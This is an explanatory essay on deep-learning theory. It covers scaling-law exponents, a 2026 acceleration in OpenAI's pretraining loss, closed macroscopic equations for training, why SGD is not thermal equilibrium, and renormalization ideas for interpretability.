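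The network's shape had little effect on the loss. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers and a similar number of parameters. At an exponent of 0.076, though, reducing the loss by 3% takes about 1.5 times as many parameters. Recurrent networks, an older architecture, did about as well as transformers on the first words of a text but worse on later ones.

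The exponents also depend on how researchers fit and define them. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2022 that

loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text that no model can remove. Subtracting it gives an exponent for parameters of 0.34 instead of 0.076. The two studies also gave different advice. With 100 times as much computation, Kaplan and colleagues recommended a model about 29 times as large, and Hoffmann and colleagues one about 10 times as large. Later work traced much of this disagreement to details such as which parameters to count. Physicists face similar difficulties in fitting critical exponents, but fluids and magnets agree on the values to within a few percent.

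### The acceleration of 2026

People often take scaling laws to mean that progress will be smooth. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) records how well OpenAI's base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, predict text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, and its logarithm is the loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed these figures for the evaluator METR. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and colleagues fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased internal model, and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

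A power law predicts that if computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss will fall by slightly less each year. Making the loss fall seven times as fast by adding computation alone would require the logarithm of computation to grow about seven times as fast. A company that now quadruples its computation every year would have to multiply it by 4⁷, or about 16,000, a year instead.

A more plausible explanation is that OpenAI had not been scaling up its base models steadily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The pseudonymous writer gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, says that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research and spare computation at once. On this account, the flat period was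 as unusual as the steep one.

Some of the flatness may also come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for the new way of dividing text into tokens that came with GPT-4o. The new method produces fewer tokens, each harder to predict, so without a correction it would hide some of the earlier improvement. This change could not by itself cause a break in 2026. The test sample is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

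The scaling laws relate loss to parameters, data and computation, not to the date, so the acceleration does not refute them. Better training methods can lower the whole curve without changing its exponent. At an exponent of 0.05, a method that reduces the loss by 5% lowers it as much as using 2.8 times the computation. Distinguishing a lower curve from a steeper one requires training models of several sizes with each method, and a plot of loss against release date is not enough. But the acceleration limits what the laws can predict. Someone who knew the exponents in 2025 could not have forecast the loss in late 2026 without also knowing how OpenAI's methods and computation would change.

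Loss is also an incomplete guide to what models can do. Kaplan, now at Anthropic, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated the size of this effect for reasoning models whose weights are public. Among models with the same base perplexity, scores on an index of capabilities rose 52% as fast as the best public models' scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other text. By Robertson's test for the kettle, the rest of a model's training remains relevant to its capabilities even when its loss is known.

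### Why agreement is not yet an explanation

Even a perfectly reliable scaling law could have a less interesting explanation than universality. Most large language models are transformers, learn from overlapping collections of web text and use similar versions of gradient descent. They may follow the same law because they share these features, rather than because their differences don't matter. Comparing more models of the same kind cannot distinguish these explanations, just as testing many samples of pure iron fluoride would not show that adding zinc changes its critical exponents.

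For magnets, physicists can use the RG to calculate which differences shrink as they remove detail and which grow. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* says that the robustness of scaling laws "hints at some degree of universality", but that researchers lack a precise notion of scale for data or models and a precise way to coarse-grain them. It provides both for a restricted class of networks and derives the exponent of the learning curve from the spectra of the kernel and the target.

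That derivation suggests a stronger test than checking for agreement. Researchers could measure the two spectra for several architectures and predict, before training any large models, which architectural changes will alter the exponent and which will not. If networks that learn their own features followed these predictions, this would be evidence that the average loss depends on the spectra and not on the remaining details.

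## Macroscopic equations for training

A scaling law predicts a network's final loss, but not the course of its training. Predicting the course from a few macro-variables requires variables whose changes under gradient descent can be computed from their current values alone, and these can be hard to find even for a network with two weights.

### Two weights and a conserved quantity

Take again the two-weight network of Wang and colleagues, whose output u is the product of two positive weights, a and w, and which gradient flow trains towards an output of 2. The output does not close on its own, but it does together with K = a² + w²:

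du/dt = K(2 − u) and dK/dt = 4u(2 − u).

This pair has as many variables as the network has weights, but one can still save a variable. The equations imply that K² − 4u², which equals (a² − w²)², never changes during training. Marcotte, Peyré and Gribonval (2025), in *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks*, use conserved quantities like this one to eliminate variables. If λ is the starting value of a² − w², then K = √(λ² + 4u²) at all times, and

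du/dt = √(λ² + 4u²) × (2 − u).

We can now predict the output's future values from its current value if we know the constant λ, which is 0 for the starting weights (1, 1) and 3.75 for (2, ½). Similarly, physicists need to know the total energy of an isolated gas but don't have to track it, because it stays constant.

### Frozen and changing kernels

With several training inputs, K becomes a matrix called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for two inputs measures how much a training step that corrects the output on one of them also moves the output on the other. (The kernel of the Gaussian-process theory compares the outputs themselves.) If this matrix stayed constant, the outputs on the training inputs would close without any further variables. The two-weight network shows when that is a good approximation:

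| Starting weights | K at the start | K at the end | Time for the output to reach 1.9 | Time if K were frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.74 | 1.15 |
| (2, ½) | 4.25 | 5.48 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 100.07 | 0.023 | 0.023 |

In the last row, w only has to rise from 0.1 to 0.2 to double the output, so K hardly changes.

Very wide networks can behave as the last row describes, because each of their many weights needs to move only slightly. Whether they do depends on the scale of the output, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. Dividing the sum over the last hidden layer by the square root of the width gives the "lazy" regime, in which the kernel stays fixed and the hidden representations barely change. Dividing it by the width gives the "rich" regime, in which the weights have to move further to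 produce the same output, so the kernel changes and the network learns features.

A network of finite width can show both regimes. Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment in which 200 neurons learn a function defined by three target neurons. When they multiplied the network's output by 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target neurons. When they multiplied it by 30, the loss also fell, but the weights hardly moved.

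Frozen-kernel theories leave out feature learning, but they may be fairly accurate for fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning.

### Fifteen variables for 720 weights

Wang and colleagues' closure theorem also covers changing kernels. It states that a set of smooth macro-variables closes if and only if all micro-states with the same values of those variables also have the same rates of change for them. This is the continuous-time version of the condition g(T(x)) = G(g(x)). To look for a closed set, one can differentiate each macro-variable and, if the result contains a new combination of weights, add that combination and differentiate it too. For the two-weight network, this procedure stops after adding K. In general, it may not stop until there are as many variables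 as weights.

It stops early for one kind of non-linear network. Each hidden neuron computes wx + b from a single number x, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU activation), and multiplies by an output weight a. The network's output is the average over m neurons. Wang and colleagues group together neurons that are active on the same training inputs. Within a group, every neuron obeys

da/dt = pw + qb, dw/dt = pa, db/dt = qa,

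where p and q depend on the network's current errors and are the same for the whole group. The rate of change of aw, for example, is p(a² + w²) + q(wb). Averaging over the group leaves p and q outside the average, so averages of products of weights depend only on other averages of products. Five are enough: those of aw, ab, wb, a² + w² and a² + b². Together, the groups' averages determine the outputs on the training inputs and the kernel.

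The test network had 240 neurons, with 720 weights and biases. For three training inputs and three groups of neurons, its macroscopic description needed 15 variables. The equations for these variables reproduced the network's outputs during training with an error of about 10⁻¹³, while a frozen-kernel approximation drifted away from them. Since the equations are exact, the small error mainly confirms the algebra and the code. The drift is more informative because it shows that the kernel was changing and that 15 variables could track the change.

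The same equations apply at every width. In runs with 60 to 1,920 neurons, the difference between the networks and the infinite-width solution fell roughly as 1/√m, as expected for averages over independent neurons.

However, the equations hold only while no neuron switches on or off for any training input, and the run was short enough that none did. A neuron that switches takes its weights to another group, and those weights can't be recovered from the averages. The number of groups can also grow with the number of inputs. N inputs on a line can produce 2N − 1 groups of neurons that are active on at least one input, so at five averages per group, 1,000 inputs could require 9,995 variables. If every neuron had its own group, five averages would replace each neuron's three numbers. Smooth activations such as GELU have no general closure of this kind.

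The 15 variables also predict the outputs only on the three training inputs. The network's output is piecewise linear in x, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on. Each kink has a position, −b/w, and a change of slope, aw/m. Doubling a while halving w and b changes neither, so it leaves the function the same. If all the w's are positive and the kinks are distinct, the m positions and m slope changes can be adjusted independently. Wang and colleagues prove that any smooth macro-description that reproduces the whole function exactly then needs at least 2m variables, compared with the network's 3m weights and biases. For 240 neurons, that is at least 480 variables, compared with 720 weights and biases.

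The bound still allows a good approximation. A few numbers might describe a curve with 240 small kinks well enough for most purposes, just as the gas law is useful although it leaves out fluctuations.

### Why exact closure is rare

Conserved quantities also close the description of larger networks with one input, one output and any number of linear hidden neurons. If K is now the sum of the squares of all the weights, the equations for u and K are the same as for the two-weight network. A network with 1,000 hidden neurons has 2,000 weights, but the equation for its output closes once one knows a single constant.

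With more inputs or outputs this usually fails. In *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) studies linear networks with one hidden layer that is wider than both the input and the output. The macro-variable is the product of the two weight matrices, which determines the output on every input. Tao proves that if the starting weights come from a continuous random distribution, this product closes with probability zero unless the network has one input and one output. Closure here requires the same kernel formula to work for every smooth loss function, so a simpler description could still exist for one particular loss. The proof also does not exclude approximate closure.

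Marcotte and colleagues show that closure is possible when the starting weights are "balanced", meaning that they satisfy certain relations between the layers. They also find variables that close for ReLU networks of any depth, for a set of starting weights that includes some arbitrarily near any given choice. But these variables compress the network very little. In a network with 784 inputs, one hidden layer and 10 outputs, each hidden neuron has 794 weights (ignoring biases), and the new variables replace these with 793 numbers.

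### Averages that close in large systems

Physicists had already found useful approximate closures by letting some part of the system become large. In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla studied a "student" network that learns from examples labelled by a fixed "teacher" network. The inputs have very many components, all independent and Gaussian, and the student sees each example once. The macro-variables, or order parameters, are the overlaps between the weights of each pair of neurons:

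R_in = w_i · w*_n / N and Q_ik = w_i · w_k / N,

where w_i belongs to student neuron i, w*_n to teacher neuron n, and N is the number of input components. With 784 components and four neurons in each network, 26 changing overlaps replace the 3,136 weights in the student's first layer.

The average here is over the random inputs. Apart from its direction, an input affects the training step only through the weighted sums it produces in the neurons, and its direction matters only through its overlap with the weights. For Gaussian inputs, these sums are jointly Gaussian, and their variances and covariances are the overlaps between weight vectors. The average change in these overlaps therefore depends only on their current values. Each example changes them by about 1/N, so the random deviations largely cancel over many examples. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient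 descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved that for smooth, bounded activations the error of these equations is at most of order 1/√N over a fixed stretch of training.

The equations also describe feature learning. At first every student neuron has about the same overlap with every teacher neuron, and the error stays on a long plateau. The student neurons then specialize, each matching a different teacher neuron, and the error drops sharply.

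The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, so the method suits narrow networks. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons in each network, there would be about 1.5 million changing overlaps, compared with one million weights.

Mean-field theory instead lets the number of hidden neurons grow without bound. *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layers Neural Networks* (2018) is one of several papers that introduced it for networks with one hidden layer. The theory describes a network by the distribution of its neurons' weights, much as Boltzmann described a gas by a distribution over its molecules. A neuron's training depends on the other neurons only through the network's output, which is an average over this distribution. The distribution therefore determines how each neuron's weights change, and so how the distribution itself changes. In the limit of infinitely many neurons,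 the randomness of the starting weights no longer matters.

The variable is now a whole function, however, and for images of 784 pixels that function depends on at least 784 weights per neuron. A grid with only ten values for each weight would have 10⁷⁸⁴ cells. *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023) derives the mean-field equations from the Saad–Solla equations.

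Dynamical mean-field theory also averages over the neurons of very wide networks, but it follows kernels instead of the distribution of weights. These kernels measure the similarity of hidden activations, and of the gradients that train them, for every pair of examples at every pair of training times. The equations for the kernels are closed because each neuron is affected by the others only through the kernels, which no longer fluctuate at infinite width. The kernels can change during training, so the theory includes feature learning. But the equations depend on the history of training, not only its current state. For 100 examples and 1,000 steps, one kernel has 10 billion entries.

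### Where two moments stop being enough

Real networks often have widths and input dimensions of similar size, which is difficult for all of these methods. In *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026) return to the teacher and student but let both sizes grow in proportion. They follow the average overlap and the average squared overlap, both between student and teacher and within the student, instead of every individual overlap.

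Early in training these four numbers are enough, because the individual overlaps between student and teacher are small and normally distributed, so their mean and variance describe them completely. The student first learns the linear part of the teacher's function and then, if the activation has one, the quadratic part. In simulations with 400 hidden neurons and 100 inputs, the equations predicted the loss accurately until it reached a plateau, although the student had 40,000 weights.

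By then the student's weights match the teacher's only up to a rotation that mixes the neurons. Many different sets of weights give the same linear and quadratic parts and nearly the same loss, but the next stage of training depends on which set the student has, because some student neurons start to align with particular teacher neurons. Their overlaps become outliers from the bell curve, so the two moments no longer determine the rest and the equations fail. Zhou and colleagues found no small closed set of variables for this stage.

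They could still predict when it begins. At a fixed learning rate, the number of steps grows roughly as

k^(1 + r/2),

where k is the width and r is the degree of the first term beyond the quadratic in a particular expansion of the activation. For ReLU, r is 4, so doubling the width multiplies the wait by nearly eight. The formula, which also has a logarithmic correction, agreed with experiments on networks up to 560 neurons wide. The set-up is idealized, with Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels and fixed output weights. But it gives a clear case in which a macro-description works for the loss and then breaks down when individual neurons acquire distinct roles.

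### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and 12 co-authors argue that results like these are the beginnings of a general theory, which they call *learning mechanics*. It would use mathematics to predict aggregate quantities during training, such as the loss, and would aim to describe typical behavior accurately instead of giving worst-case guarantees. Their evidence comes from solvable models, infinite limits, simple empirical laws, a better understanding of training settings, and similarities between different networks.

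One empirical law concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss as a function of the weights. During gradient descent on the full dataset with learning rate η, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η (200 for η = 0.01) and stays near it. On a simple quadratic loss with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηS, so the steps overshoot by more and more once S exceeds 2/η. In real networks, the resulting oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions, which keeps the sharpness from rising further. Gradient flow has no such limit because its steps are infinitely small. Equations based on it can therefore miss part of real training, although researchers have modelled the average path well by adding a penalty on curvature.

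Much of the programme assumes what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They acknowledge that nobody has made it precise or proved it. It would be false if being finite gave networks a general advantage that nothing else could provide. The order of limits also matters, because a network with infinitely many parameters and a fixed dataset can fit the data perfectly, so it cannot reproduce how loss depends on model size.

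Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the features and algorithms inside trained networks, as complementary to their own programme, learning mechanics. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Learning mechanics could explain how a mechanism forms during training, or test assumptions, for example that features correspond to directions in activation space. Interpretability supplies phenomena for learning mechanics to explain. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that supports the research, Simon says that quantum physics alone can hardly explain cognition, but that explaining why neurons fire requires atomic physics.

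Sceptics object that decades of work have produced no such theory, and that solvable models are far simpler than language models. Simon and colleagues reply that large networks are recent and unusually easy to measure, and that a partial theory can be useful before a complete one exists. Their best example is a rule based on the rich infinite-width limit, which lets engineers tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a much wider one. They concede that the theory doesn't fully explain why the rule works so well at practical widths.

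Some AI safety researchers accept that a theory may emerge but doubt that it will be broad or useful enough to deserve the paper's title. They point out that engineers could have found the learning-rate rule by experiment, and that learning mechanics does not try to identify the algorithm a particular network has learned. Someone auditing a model for a hidden behavior would need to know that algorithm, and correctly predicting the model's loss might not reveal it.

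## Why training is not thermal equilibrium

The renormalization calculations for wide networks and the droplet theory of grokking both assume that training ends in a Boltzmann distribution over the weights. This assumption is convenient because one can then in principle calculate every average from the loss and the temperature, without knowing the history of training. It holds for one idealized training method, but not for the way people usually train networks.

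### When training has a Boltzmann distribution

Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise added to every weight, where the noise has the same strength in every direction and at every point in weight space. With weight decay included, as in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks*, the steady state is a Boltzmann distribution.

A single weight θ shows why. Let V(θ) be the loss plus the weight-decay penalty, and let p(θ) be the probability density of the weight across many runs. The gradient carries probability downhill at a rate −V′p, while noise of strength T spreads it from crowded regions to empty ones at a rate −Tp′. In a steady state, the total current must be the same everywhere. Helias and colleagues point out that it must then be zero, because the weight can't keep streaming towards infinity. Solving −V′p − Tp′ = 0 gives

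p ∝ e^(−V/T).

With several weights, this distribution still makes the current vanish in every direction, so detailed balance holds. *Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) describes detailed balance as the condition that, in the steady state, each trajectory is as likely as its reverse.

Yaida (2018) notes in *Fluctuation-dissipation relations for stochastic gradient descent* that without weight decay, a classifier trained with the common cross-entropy loss may have no steady state, because its weights can keep growing.

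Even Langevin training can take extremely long to reach equilibrium. The weights may have to cross a barrier to move from one low-loss region to another, and the average time to cross it grows as e^(ΔL/T), where ΔL is the barrier's height. If ΔL is ten times T, halving T makes the crossing take about 22,000 times as long.

### Where the noise in SGD comes from

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes each step from a random batch of examples, so its gradient is a noisy estimate of the average over the whole dataset. The exact macroscopic equations of Wang and colleagues leave this noise out because they assume every step uses all the data. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, explain that the learning rate divided by the batch size acts roughly as a temperature. But the noise varies with direction and position, so a single temperature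 cannot describe it.

The noise varies greatly with direction. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference*, measured it in small image classifiers and found that almost all of it was confined to between 0.3% and 2% of the possible directions.

Because gradient noise varies with the weights, it can vanish at a minimum, and the weights then stop moving. Suppose a network with one weight w multiplies its input by w and is trained to map 1 to 3 and 2 to 6. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradients for the two examples are w − 3 and 4(w − 3). With a batch size of one, each step uses one of these gradients at random, so the noise shrinks as w approaches 3 and is zero at w = 3. Under a Boltzmann distribution at any temperature above zero, the weight would keep fluctuating.

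Noise that grows with distance from the minimum can also make large excursions much more common. For a loss of ½x² and a constant noise strength of ½, the steady state is proportional to e^(−x²), and x lies beyond ±3 about 0.002% of the time. If the noise strength is ½(1 + x²) instead, the steady state is proportional to (1 + x²)⁻², and that share rises to 1.4%. Researchers have reported such heavy tails in real gradient noise, but Huang and Deng report that their cause is still disputed. In language models, the tails may arise because some words are much more common than others.

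Practical training runs also end early, often while the learning rate is still falling. Chaudhari and Soatto acknowledge this gap between their steady-state theory and practice, where training lasts only a few passes through the data.

### An example with two weights

Take two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(x² + 3y²). Its curvature matrix H has 1 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let the noise matrix be

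D = [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]],

where random kicks during a short time dt have covariance 2D dt. The off-diagonal 0.5 means that x and y tend to receive kicks in the same direction. The covariance matrix Σ of the steady state solves the Lyapunov equation

HΣ + ΣH = 2D.

Its entries give 2Σ_xx = 2, 6Σ_yy = 2 and 4Σ_xy = 1, so the variances are 1 and ⅓ and the covariance is 0.25. A Boltzmann distribution at temperature 1 has the same variances but zero covariance, so measuring each weight separately would not reveal the difference. The table compares this noise matrix with two others.

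| Noise matrix D | Variances of x and y | Covariance | Average loss from x and from y | Boltzmann for this loss? | Circulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1, ⅓ | 0 | ½, ½ | Yes | No |
| [[1, 0], [0, 3]] | 1, 1 | 0 | ½, 1½ | No | No |
| [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 1]] | 1, ⅓ | 0.25 | ½, ½ | No | Yes |

In a linear system like this one, detailed balance holds if and only if H and D commute (HD = DH). They don't commute in the last row, where the top right entry is 0.5 in HD and 1.5 in DH, so probability circulates clockwise around the minimum. The average flow takes about 13 units of time to complete a circuit, while a displacement in x shrinks by a factor of e in one unit, so a typical run looks like jitter rather than an orbit.

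Comparing the weights at different times still reveals the circulation. The covariance between y now and x one unit later is 0.25e⁻¹, or 0.092, but between x now and y one unit later it is only 0.25e⁻³, or 0.012. Reversing time would swap these numbers. The rate of entropy production measures how quickly evidence about the direction of time builds up. Here it is ⅓ per unit of time, so after nine units the average log odds in favour of the correct direction are 3, or about 20 to 1.

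The middle row shows a milder failure of equilibrium. The noise is stronger where the loss is steeper, so the distribution doesn't follow the loss, but detailed balance holds because probability can't circulate when a single weight moves along a line. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* explains that circulating currents show up clearly only in two or more dimensions.

### Early evidence from real networks

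Chaudhari and Soatto showed that, under their assumptions, SGD still minimizes a free energy. It consists of the average of a potential Φ minus an entropy term, whose weight is half the learning rate divided by the batch size. But Φ equals the loss only if the noise is uniform. In the last row of the table, the steady state is e^(−Φ) with

Φ = (8x² − 12xy + 24y²)/13,

which one can find only by knowing the noise as well as the loss. To look for circulation, they trained a small network on shrunken images of digits for 100,000 epochs. The weights' movements had slow periodic components and stayed correlated for far longer than those of a random walk. Chaudhari and Soatto concluded that the most likely paths are closed loops.

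Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, studied larger networks and disputed the closed loops. They resumed the training of five standard image classifiers whose performance had already levelled off. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and drifted ever further from where they had been. In one network, ResNet-18, the loss was about six times as curved in one direction as in another, but the weights spread about equally in both. The middle row of the table has the same pattern, and Kunin and colleagues likewise assume that the noise is proportional to the curvature. After fitting one number, their theory also predicted the speed for a range of learning rates, batch sizes and momentum settings. (Momentum makes each step continue part of the previous one.)

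The theory predicts oscillations at many unrelated frequencies, so the trajectory would fill a surface without closing into a loop. ResNet-18 did show noisy rotations, but these were between a weight's position and its velocity rather than between two weights. Such rotations are weaker evidence against equilibrium than they seem, because a pendulum jostled by air molecules has the same rotation even in thermal equilibrium. A film of the pendulum would look normal played backwards, since reversing time also reverses the velocity. The unequal noise in different directions is the clearer departure from a Boltzmann distribution.

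Yaida found relations that need neither uniform noise nor detailed balance. If training has reached a steady state, the average squared size of the weights must stay the same after another step. Writing g for the batch gradient, η for the learning rate and L for the loss, and expanding the square of θ − ηg, gives

⟨θ·∇L⟩ = (η/2)⟨|g|²⟩.

Both sides of the relation are easy to measure during training. In tests on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, the two sides converged, more slowly at lower learning rates. Yaida used their agreement as a signal to lower the learning rate, and reached accuracies comparable to those from a preset schedule. But the relation can hold before a network has fully settled, and checking it cannot detect circulation. In the two-weight example, the continuous-time version equates the average of x² + 3y² with the sum of the diagonal entries of D. Both equal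 2 in the first and last rows of the table.

Yaida also objects to treating SGD as a continuous random process, which Chaudhari and Soatto do. As the learning rate goes to zero, the noise vanishes too, leaving ordinary gradient flow. Unlike the equilibrium state of a gas, the steady state of SGD can depend on part of the training history. At a low learning rate, for instance, networks may remain in whichever low-loss region they reached first.

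### Thermodynamic relations for training

Recent work recovers parts of thermodynamics without assuming a full Boltzmann distribution. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamics*, start from the finite size of SGD's steps. To first order in the learning rate, SGD behaves like gradient flow on a modified loss,

L + (η/4)⟨|g|²⟩,

plus any weight decay. For a loss of ½x² and η = 0.1, one step multiplies x by 0.9. Gradient flow over the same time multiplies it by 0.9048 on the original loss and 0.9003 on the modified one. Ziyin and colleagues call the added term an effective entropy and its slope an entropic force, which favours weights with small gradients.

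In the network whose output is the product of two weights, a and w, this force erodes a² − w², which gradient flow conserves. Each SGD step multiplies this difference by

1 − η²r²,

where r is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. If r has a typical size of 1 and η is 0.1, the difference shrinks by about 1% per step. For the starting weights (2, ½), it falls from 3.75 to below 0.04 in 460 steps. Noisy labels keep r from vanishing, so the network gradually forgets how it started. Irreversibility here makes a macro-description simpler, because one no longer needs to know the starting value of a² − w². If the network fits every example exactly before this happens, r goes to zero and some of the memory remains.

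Ziyin and colleagues derive similar balances for larger networks. Without weight decay, every layer of a ReLU network should end up with the same average squared gradient, much as equipartition gives every vibration in a gas the same average energy. In their experiments, balance between the layers improved as the effective entropy fell. They also prove that the hidden layers of different deep linear networks become perfectly aligned, up to rotation and scale, at the minimum of the modified loss. They present this as a proof of the Platonic representation hypothesis, but it assumes no weight decay and the limit of a small learning rate. They show that weight decay alone does not produce the alignment. The theory also requires exact symmetries, such as the freedom to double a and halve w. In one experiment the loss surface kept sharpening while the effective entropy rose, which the first-order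 theory cannot explain.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training*, rely on a gap between timescales, as thermodynamics does for a gas behind a slow piston. They picture the loss as a river valley, where the weights bounce quickly between steep sides while drifting slowly downstream. If a valley direction has curvature s and gradient noise of variance σ², its weight settles to a variance of about ησ²/2s. The average extra loss is s/2 times this, or

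ησ²/4.

The curvature cancels, so every steep direction contributes equally and the learning rate plays the part of temperature.

Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, by lowering the learning rate to different final values over the last 1,000 of 10,000 steps. The final loss was close to 3.145 plus 110 times the final learning rate. At a rate of 0.0006, the second term is 0.066. At final rates below about 0.00005, the loss rose again, which they attribute to lowering the rate too quickly for the weights to adjust. The straight line fits their theory, but many smooth relationships look straight over a short range. Equal contributions also require equal noise in every steep direction. In the middle row of the table, where noise grows with curvature, y contributes three times as much loss as x.

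Gradient descent with added uniform noise has a rigorous free-energy description for very wide networks with one hidden layer. The free energy combines the loss with the entropy of the distribution of neurons. Huang and Deng report that, under convexity and other conditions, the free energy falls exponentially to its minimum, and the error for a finite network of N neurons shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Ordinary SGD doesn't meet the uniform-noise condition.

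### Imposing an equilibrium on a trained network

One can also leave aside how training produced the weights and study the loss around them. Starting from trained weights θ*, researchers define a new distribution

p(θ) ∝ e^(−L(θ)/T − γ|θ − θ*|²/2),

where the last term keeps the weights near θ*. They then sample from it by Langevin dynamics. This creates an equilibrium by construction, whether or not training ever reached one.

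The *local learning coefficient*, for which Edmund Lau and colleagues developed an estimator in 2023, measures how quickly the average loss rises with temperature. At low T, and with a weak enough pull towards θ*, it is approximately

(⟨L⟩ − L(θ*))/T.

A direction in which the loss rises as x² adds ½ to the coefficient, one in which it rises as x⁴ adds ¼, and a flat one adds nothing. The coefficient therefore acts as a count of the directions in which the loss rises, with flatter ones counting for less. For the loss ½(x² + 3y²), the coefficient is 1, whichever noise matrix in the table produced the weights.

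Susceptibilities measure responses. Garrett Baker and colleagues introduced them for language models in 2025, by asking how a component of a network would respond to a slight change in the data, such as a larger share of computer code. If the change turns the loss into L + hA, with h small, the average of any quantity O in the imposed distribution changes at the rate

−Cov(O, A)/T.

Fluctuations in the original distribution are therefore enough to predict the response. In a transformer with about three million parameters, the responses separated attention heads, which move information between tokens, by role. One of these roles was continuing repeated sequences.

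The two-weight example shows why the imposed equilibrium is necessary. Adding hy to the loss moves the average of y by −h/3 and leaves the average of x unchanged. The covariance formula at T = 1 gives both results correctly for the Boltzmann distribution, but with the covariance of 0.25 from the circulating steady state, it would wrongly predict that the average of x moves by −h/4.

These measurements depend only on the final weights, the data and the sampling settings, so two runs that reached the same weights by different routes would give the same results. Repeating them on weights saved during training can show roughly when a structure appeared, but not whether the noise, the learning rate or the order of the examples caused it. A susceptibility also doesn't predict what retraining on the changed data would produce, since a new run could reach very different weights. The sampler may also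 fail to converge, and the results depend on the choice of T and γ.

### Macro-laws without detailed balance

Without a Boltzmann distribution, theorists lose the standard reason for assigning probabilities to sets of weights according to their loss. But closure doesn't require a Boltzmann distribution. The four-state system that cycles from a to b to c to d never steps backwards, so it violates detailed balance completely, yet its groups P and Q still alternate by an exact rule.

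Universality can also survive outside equilibrium. In directed percolation, a model of spreading activity, active sites can activate their neighbours or become inactive. If all activity dies out, it cannot restart, which rules out detailed balance. The transition between activity that dies out and activity that persists still has its own universality class. In 2007 Kazumasa Takeuchi and colleagues measured one of its exponents in a turbulent liquid crystal and obtained 0.59 ± 0.04, compared with 0.58 in simulations of the model.

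Keiichi Tamai and colleagues reported in 2025 that signals passing through deep networks undergo similar transitions. Once two inputs produce identical activations in one layer, their activations stay identical in every later layer. Convolutional networks appeared to belong to the directed-percolation class, and fully connected ones to a simpler class. In that work, depth takes the place of time, and the weights don't change. Huang and Deng list it as an open question whether broad classes of architectures share phase transitions, scaling laws or macroscopic descriptions.

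## Deciding which details of a trained network can be discarded

Someone checking a particular trained network for dangerous behavior has to decide which weights and activations to study and which to ignore. Physicists can ignore individual molecules because they can calculate how small the resulting error is. Methods for studying trained networks rarely include an estimate of this error.

Greenspan and colleagues want to use renormalization to decide which details of a trained network can be discarded, in a programme they call *scale-aware interpretability*. They expect "a rich analogy rather than a strict correspondence", and do not claim that modern networks are renormalizable in the strict sense of field theory.

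### Implicit and explicit renormalization

The programme distinguishes implicit renormalization, in which the network itself loses detail as it learns or processes an input, from explicit renormalization, in which a researcher simplifies the network afterwards. The researcher might cluster neurons, for example, or train a sparse autoencoder on the activations. A small autoencoder may find a single feature for scientists, which a larger one may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer.

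A trained network and the tool a researcher uses to study it each have a cutoff, beyond which they represent no further detail. The network's implicit cutoff depends on its size, data and training. Greenspan and colleagues suggest that it may appear as a gap in the kernel's eigenvalues, or as directions in activation space along which activations hardly vary. The researcher sets the tool's explicit cutoff, for example by choosing the number of features in the autoencoder. The explicit cutoff can be coarser than the implicit one but should not be finer, or the tool will show distinctions that the network never learned.

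Choosing a cutoff requires a scale that orders what the network has learned from coarse to fine. Candidates include the order of the kernel's eigenmodes, the noise level in a diffusion model, the length of a stretch of text and the depth of a layer. Greenspan and colleagues exclude width and learning rate, because these influence what a network learns but do not provide such an ordering. After discarding details, physicists rescale lengths and energies, but the numbers in a network have no units, and nobody yet knows what principle should guide their rescaling instead.

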